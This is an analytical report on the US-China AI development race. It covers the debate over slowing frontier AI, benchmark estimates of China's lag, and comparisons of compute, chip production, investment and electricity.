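# Strategic constraints on the leading states in AI development races

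## What does it mean to lead in AI and to set its pace?

The United States and China develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow. Both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military power. Since the mid-2010s, many analysts have called this contest an arms race. If they are right, neither government can freely decide how fast AI should develop or what it should be for. Each must watch its rival, deal with its own companies and investors, and work with a limited supply of chips and electricity.

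In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked AI developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Donald Trump rejected the idea a day after the essay appeared, citing China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as wanting to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Both men think the United States should stay ahead of China, but they disagree about how dangerous the systems are and how much a slowdown would shrink that lead.

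### Two ways to measure a lead

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date. The leader is the state whose developers build these systems, currently the United States, and the follower is the state in second place. Both labels are shorthand, since companies, not governments, train nearly all of these systems.

The main input to AI development is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how two rival states might pause AI development. It divides a developer's compute among three uses: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. Because all three use the same chips, a developer can slow down without switching any off, by moving chips from capability research to the other two uses.

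Two numbers describe how far ahead the leader is. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. The two numbers differ because a follower gets part of its speed from the leader, by copying its methods and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This flow of methods and results, known as knowledge diffusion, shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

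Suppose the leader stands at 106 on some scale of capability and the follower at 100, and both gain one point a month. The raw lead is six months, which is how long the follower would take to catch up at that speed if the leader stopped. Suppose, however, that the follower's own research supplies only 0.2 of its monthly point, and that diffusion supplies the other 0.8 and shrinks in proportion as the gap closes. On Gan's formula, six months after the leader stops, the follower has reached only about 104.1 and is gaining less than half a point a month. It needs about twelve months in total to catch up.

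Gan takes the figures of six and twelve months from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and describes them as judgements made for a worked example. The large share for diffusion follows from those judgements, so it is not a measurement either.

Catch-up time can also be shorter than the raw lead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would have more compute than the leader had at the same stage. A six-month lead could therefore take a year to close, or only 4.4 months. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. On that view, how long they can slow down depends on which of these figures is used for the lead.

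Months may be the wrong unit for measuring a lead in AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a few months of research matter less. Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, makes the more basic objection that people who speak of a lead seldom say what it is a lead in. He lists a dozen possibilities, including cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing, consumer adoption and scientific discovery, and points out that different countries can lead in different ones. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, China would have such a lead if it could attack American infrastructure with systems that American defenders could neither detect nor counter, regardless of how its models ranked on leaderboards.

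Defining "leader" by the frontier identifies one kind of lead, the kind that the proposals to slow down depend on. It leaves open how much power comes with that lead, so it does not answer this complaint.

### Pace, direction and who sets them

Pace is how fast AI capability grows. A state is racing if its developers work at full speed, pacing if they deliberately develop more slowly, and pausing if they stop capability gains for a time. AI Futures Project defines pacing more precisely as control over when systems above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

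Leading states can also differ in the direction of their AI development, meaning what developers build, for whom, and how openly. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from a Washington think tank, the China specialist Kyle Chan says that American laboratories concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task a person can. He says Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and most Chinese developers treat AGI as secondary. Chinese firms also release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the strongest American models stay on their makers' servers.

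A government might have a lot of influence over the direction of an AI race and very little over its pace, or the reverse. In either case, it can be said to shape the race if it would have made the same choice whatever its rival did, or if its choice changes what the rival does; otherwise, it is reacting to the rival.

American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips abroad, meet the second criterion. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese laboratories by limiting their compute. They have also changed the direction of Chinese AI, though not entirely in the way Washington wanted, since Chinese policymakers now have more reason to build a self-sufficient chip industry and Chinese developers have had to learn to do more with fewer chips.

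A leading state can also influence a rival's pace by slowing down. AI Futures Project argues that if American companies developed AI more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal, so China would slow as well. A single policy can both influence a rival's pace and react to it. The same proposals suggest that Washington set its limit on risk at the level it could reach alone while staying ahead of China, then match any similar Chinese regulation and relax the limit if China speeds up.

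The President's refusal is harder to classify. By his own explanation, it was a reaction to China. Edelman suspects that in the United States the race is largely a justification given after the decision. If he is right, the government would have refused anyway, and by the test it was not reacting to Beijing. The choice may still not have been free, since the test covers only the rival's influence, and companies or investors at home could have forced it. A government's stated reasons cannot settle the matter, because a foreign threat is a convenient reason to give. Better evidence would be how the government acts when its rival's position changes.

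### The security dilemma

When two states react to each other, each reaction can change what the other does next. International-relations scholars call the usual mechanism the security dilemma, a concept Gan takes from Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. One state acts to make itself safer. Its rival sees the new capability but cannot be sure of the motive, so it feels less safe and responds in kind. The first state then takes that response as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent more, and both may be in greater danger than before, even if neither meant to attack.

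A model that can find flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, can also find flaws in another country's software, and an outside observer has trouble telling which use its owners intend. Restraint is also risky, because a government that holds back its companies exposes itself to a rival that does not. In Gan's account, the rival has the same fear.

Even a proposal to slow down can look hostile to a rival. Amodei combined his proposal with tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called this an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. Bauschard similarly argues that an overwhelming lead, which Americans may regard as a margin of safety, may make leaders in Beijing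 think they are running out of time to act.

An arms race therefore differs from a sprint, which ends when someone crosses a known finish line. In an arms race, each side keeps responding to the other's moves, with no agreed end. Britain and Germany competed in battleships from 1897 until they went to war in 1914, without either building enough ships to settle the contest. The political scientist Charles Glaser judges many arms races wasteful and dangerous, but he allows that a state which wants only security may do well to race when attack is easier than defence, or when new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which it was ahead. A supporter of the President's position could argue that AI meets both conditions.

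"Whoever wins AI wins" implies that the race has a finish line. The best argument that it does starts from the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If that process feeds on itself, a small lead might widen until the follower could never close it, and after that only the order of arrival would matter. Edelman doubts that anyone would notice the moment, since nobody will announce that AGI has arrived and some people could argue that it already exists. Bauschard asks why the winning government should expect to control AI if it did become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

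Gan's simulations show how much the risk of a global catastrophe can depend on what winning the race is assumed to achieve. In one scenario, both states pause for 24 months while safety research continues, and then resume. If the first arrival at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps through some defensive intervention, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent. If the follower's programme continues and stays dangerous until it reaches the same level, the probability is 79 percent. The difference comes entirely from this assumption, though the scenario is illustrative and the numbers are not forecasts.

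### Is "race" the right word?

Chan and Edelman both think that talk of an AI race is oversimplified, partly because the United States and China have different goals. JPMorganChase takes much the same view in a report, which describes Washington as betting on the most advanced models and Beijing increasingly on deployment. If power comes from the spread of AI use through an economy, the state with the best model could still come out behind. Their other objection concerns why people call it a race. Ryan Hass, who hosts the podcast, notes that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its drive for more energy production and its limits on regulating AI companies. On that view, people use the word mainly to win domestic arguments.

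Edelman himself supplies part of a fair reply. He grants that people on both sides see a race and act on that belief, and he thinks the idea is more deeply built into Chinese politics than into American policy. That belief is enough to create a security dilemma, because two governments that each believe the other is racing will behave much as if it were true.

Their conduct fits this belief. JPMorganChase observes that policymakers in both capitals have sped up their own industries and, in some cases, restricted the other country's access to essential parts of the AI supply chain. The two industries have different aims but still compete for the same customers. According to figures from *Fortune* cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that the measurement firm Larridin tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models.

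The two states also want some things that only one of them can have, such as being the one that writes the rules for AI. In its scenarios for the two countries in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading states can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the premise is plausible.

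The word "race" therefore describes the pressure on the two governments reasonably well but their goals rather badly, because a government can be under real pressure to go faster even when no one knows what winning would mean.

### What limits the choice

Four things constrain both states. The most obvious is the rival, which may advance while the other holds back. Domestic firms and investors also push against restraint, at least in the United States, where Chan cites estimates of a trillion dollars or more in spending on data centres and computing infrastructure in 2027, which investors will want to recover. Physical supply limits how fast each country can move. American developers have far more compute but wait a long time for new power to reach the grid, while China has spare electricity but too few advanced chips. Finally, each government is unsure where the other stands. Asked how large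 the American lead was, Edelman could say only that it is three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks.

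## How far ahead of China is the United States in AI capability?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, a narrower range than Edelman's three to eighteen months. A few show almost no gap. All of these measurements compare existing models, so they estimate the raw lead and not the catch-up time.

### Months behind on a combined score

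A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Any one benchmark covers only a few skills, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fixes the scale so that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

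OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed its score until Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, did so in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of nearly eight points equals six to seven months. The newest estimate is second-hand but similar. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

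Epoch also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which stay on their makers' servers. This lag is a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months.

Epoch's method for calculating that figure favors the open models. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of them. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. Estimates of four and seven months may therefore describe the same difference in scores.

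### Why users see a near-tie

The performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The evidence is an American lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a website where users type a question and vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was rated 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

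The 39-point difference is more informative than the percentage, which means little because the zero point of a chess-style scale is arbitrary. Under the standard formula, a model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, which is about 56 percent for 39 points. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 was rated above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000, so GPT-4 would have won at least 85 percent of the votes. Users have therefore come to find Chinese models almost as good as American ones.

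A model with a 56 percent share of the votes could still be many months ahead, because strong models from both countries answer easy questions well. Suppose nine in ten questions are easy and votes on them split evenly, while the stronger model wins every vote on the remaining tenth. Its total share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 55 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points, even if the weaker model fails every hard question. Users also cannot always tell which of two expert-sounding answers is correct.

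Arena does little to separate strong models, as the American companies' ratings show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI at 1,481, closer to ByteDance than to Anthropic, but on Epoch's index OpenAI's best model that month scored slightly higher than Anthropic's.

Something similar may explain the strongest recent evidence that China has caught up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, based on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions. The American lead on it fell from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May, and then to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. That 2.3-point difference put DeepSeek in sixth place, so the best models' scores on this test are very close together. Only three of the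 15 ranked models were Chinese.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The gap is larger on harder tasks. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at that point, though still behind American models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. That evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas and, according to Digital Today, placed V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5.

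*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested V4 Pro on cyberattack skills alone and got a different answer. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also ran a longer test, "The Last Ones", in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 successive steps. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier in cyber skills.

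Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in these tests, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network. UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. The American models in the comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. Two released that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and it does not assume that Chinese developers will match them as quickly.

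Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of coding the front end, the part of a program that users see. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the blogger scaling01.

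A week after the announcement, the two governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29, though K3 did finish the attack once in ten attempts.

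These results are strong evidence of a gap in offensive cyber skills but much weaker evidence about anything else. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, rather than what the public can get from them. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the outcome, though British involvement and the use of a public benchmark reduce that concern.

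### Which way the errors run

Two of the main errors make the American lead look smaller than it is. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If American companies had internal models three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies released everything at once, a measured lag of seven months would really be ten. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though less so if the open-weight models they publish are their best.

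Training towards benchmarks pushes the estimates in the same direction. Developers can raise a model's score on public tests without improving the model much at other tasks. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks their developers may be tuning their models more for the public tests.

At least one error makes the lead look longer than it is. UK AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them, though only slightly by its own account. The errors that make the lead look shorter seem larger, so the true lead is probably somewhat longer than the published one, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

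The gap also depends on when it is measured. A lag counted in months drops on the day a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Headlines appear mostly on release days, when the gap is smallest. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models across many benchmarks, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September the model was ninth, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

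### From GPT-4 to late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and on Epoch's index no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That 14-month lag is the longest on record. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, only four months later, in January 2025. R1 cost less than similar American models, and its success disrupted stock markets around the world.

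Stanford HAI found that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. On Epoch's index, however, R1 scored about three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before R1. R1 is better evidence that a Chinese laboratory could cheaply reproduce a new American method within months than that China had caught up. The lag grew again after OpenAI released o3.

The measures have since moved in different directions:

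| Measure | Earlier gap | Latest gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, by country | 14 months (spring 2024) | 6 to 7 months (autumn 2026) | Closed sharply by early 2025, no clear trend since |
| ECI, open-weight against closed | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| Arena ratings | Over 300 points (May 2023) | 39 points (March 2026) | Closing |
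| LiveBench | 15 percent (early 2026) | 3 percent (October 2026) | Closing |
| UK AISI cyber tests | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Closing |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 third (July 2026) | 65 points against 47 (November 2026) | Widening since July |

The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the last row come from a Tom's Hardware article. It notes that Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, so part of the drop comes from the change of test. The article also suggests that the lag could reach nine months now that Chinese laboratories find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to distil American models. That is a projection, and the LiveBench result from the month before suggests the opposite.

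On Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. That lead is larger than the 2.7 percent gap between the top US and Chinese models, so the top Chinese model on Arena cannot have been open-weight. Comparing open with closed models may therefore make China look slightly further behind than it is.

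The evidence is consistent with China having narrowed the gap considerably between 2023 and early 2025. Since then, its lag seems to have shrunk with each major Chinese release and grown again with the American releases that followed. The cyber tests are the best evidence that the gap was still closing in 2026, but they do not yet show whether Chinese models can match the American advances of April 2026.

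### What Chinese researchers expect

Some developers of Chinese models doubt that China will soon overtake the United States. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years. He said that American companies could devote large amounts of compute to the next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening. He thought Chinese successes with open-weight models could mislead people because most American models were closed.

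Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who had worked at OpenAI, was more hopeful. He argued that once someone has discovered a method, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and often improve on parts of it, as Chinese manufacturers did with electric cars. He said success would depend partly on whether China could build its own advanced chipmaking machines. R1 fits his argument well, but a country can become very good at reproducing discoveries without being the first to make them.

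All three spoke before Kimi K3 appeared, and each had reasons to slant his answer. A researcher might stress the gap to get more chips or play it down to recruit. Still, Lin's and Tang's doubts are consistent with most of the measurements.

Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans, including many in Washington, keep describing China as catching up in AI or even winning, although test after test has shown it behind. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks they confuse the capability gap with China's other strengths, such as talent and electricity, and often misjudge those too. For example, returnees like Yao attract attention, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable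 with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

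## How do the two countries compare in chips, investment and electricity?

The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models, and it is growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, breaks down Epoch's figures by year. The American share was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

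### Where the chips go

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory in one unit. Epoch could therefore use customs records to trace the chips to their destinations (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Chips that China makes for itself do not cross a border, so Epoch adds them from data on domestic production.

China received about 18 percent of the chips by number, but less than 10 percent of the computing power. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. If China's share of computing power is taken as 10 percent, its average chip has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere, since (10/18) ÷ (90/82) is 0.51. China relies on less powerful chips, both its own and the foreign ones that American export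 controls allow.

Customs data are an imperfect guide to the chip trade. US imports recorded under the code for graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, are far lower than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest (Federal Reserve, 2026). The data also show smuggling only indirectly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz tentatively attributes the gap to smuggled chips.

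Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute, implying a total of about two million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of 2.8 million, perhaps because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Two writers reached that figure separately, one by adding up every source of chips and the other by working back from what Chinese models need, but ChinaTalk considers it accurate only to within an order of magnitude. If China had twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, the United States would still have more than three times as much as China.

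The United States also has more of the very large data centres that can train a frontier model in one place. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest. One of Huawei's main sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The gap in training compute appears to be wider than the gap in total compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers. If Chinese companies use most of their chips to serve customers, as Lin Junyang has said, that would help explain why the training gap is wider. The institute calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13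 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of it through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months match the lag on Epoch's capability index, but the institute based its analysis on that index, so the match does not independently confirm the result.

### Why the investment ratio runs from 4 to 23

Estimates of the American lead in AI investment differ by a factor of six, mainly because they count different kinds of spending:

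| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure of large technology firms, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
| Total AI spending, 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | 3.8 to 1 |

The private-investment figures come from Stanford HAI's 2026 index and cover the money that private investors put into AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of their growth with this money. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of the profits of their other businesses, and that spending does not count as private investment. Some Chinese state money also reaches companies through government guidance funds, which public bodies set up to invest in industries they favour. Heffernan notes that these funds complicate the comparison, since a count of private investment can miss them.

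Capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is a better guide to future compute. The table shows Goldman Sachs projections, reported by Heffernan, for five American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance). Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz gets nearly the same American total, $770 billion, by assuming spending keeps growing at 72 percent a year. Both totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

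A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, accepts that big US technology firms outspend their Chinese counterparts by about eight to one, but argues that this is too narrow a basis for comparing the two countries. According to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, the team expects total Chinese AI spending of $220 billion in 2026, with $160 billion for capital expenditure and $60 billion for training models and running them for users (inference).

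The team is right that counting only four companies misses a lot of Chinese construction. Huawei, for instance, is not one of Goldman's four Chinese companies, though its Horinger data centre alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion. The team's figure for Chinese capital expenditure is $58 billion, or more than 50%, higher than Goldman's, while its American total is only 10% higher.

Adding the $60 billion for training and inference is harder to justify because it can count the same chips twice. When a laboratory rents chips from Alibaba, Alibaba has already recorded their purchase as capital expenditure. The Korea Times breaks down only China's total, but if the American $840 billion is all capital expenditure, the like-for-like ratio is 840 to 160, or a little over 5 to 1.

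China also has a reported five-year programme of $295 billion, an average of $59 billion a year. The five American companies are likely to spend more than the whole $295 billion in five months at their 2026 rate. The programme would narrow the gap more if the money adds to what Chinese companies already plan to spend than if it replaces some of it.

Chinese chips also provide less computing power per dollar. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 can do about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. But the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory) per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how quickly a model can generate an answer, so Chinese companies may get better value from Huawei's chip when they serve customers than when they train models.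 Nvidia's more mature software probably increases its advantage beyond the difference in specifications.

### What Huawei can make

Chinese suppliers are taking over their home market. IDC, a market-research firm, counted about two million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Huawei had already become China's leading source of AI chips when measured by rated computing power instead of number.

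By Epoch's forecasts, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia does worldwide. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with an average power of about 0.6 of an H100, for a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with an average power of about 3.9 H100s, for a total of 23 million. The other Chinese chipmakers that IDC names shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. Even if those chips were as powerful as Huawei's, including them would raise the Chinese total to only about 6 percent of Nvidia's.

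One reason is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that only 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC (cited in Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). At those rates, SMIC has to start about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

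For a while, Huawei avoided much of this problem by using foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in violation of export controls. The firm expected SMIC to have enough capacity to make replacements once these ran out.

Memory is now the tighter limit. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up that stock in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for that year will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled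 or smuggled HBM.

Epoch also estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Chinese memory makers could cut Nvidia's memory advantage to a factor of 11. But Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's and would by then get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. More memory would therefore help China less each year unless its processors also improved.

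Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is likely to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so Huawei must get most of its planned gains by putting more silicon into each package. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits vertically, but not in Ascend chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to.

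Some people in the Chinese industry are more pessimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* reports that in March 2026 senior executives put the lag in data-centre chips at five to ten years. They were speaking at an investment forum, where a large gap supports the case for more funding.

Outsiders have underestimated Huawei's production before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. But Huawei relied heavily on foreign dies and memory, and would have trouble exceeding expectations again with Chinese parts. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch projects that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects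 Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### Can electricity make up for weaker chips?

China is well ahead in new electricity supply. Heffernan reports that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. He concludes that energy will decide the contest, because China can connect more of its weaker chips and supply them with far more electricity.

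Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips, more than five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's comparable system. Each Ascend has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the whole system delivers almost twice as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's system also uses more electricity, which a country with a plentiful supply can accept.

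Connecting more chips also creates problems that electricity cannot solve. Chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly, and they sit idle while they wait. Huawei's newest design links 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to communicate at full speed at once. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

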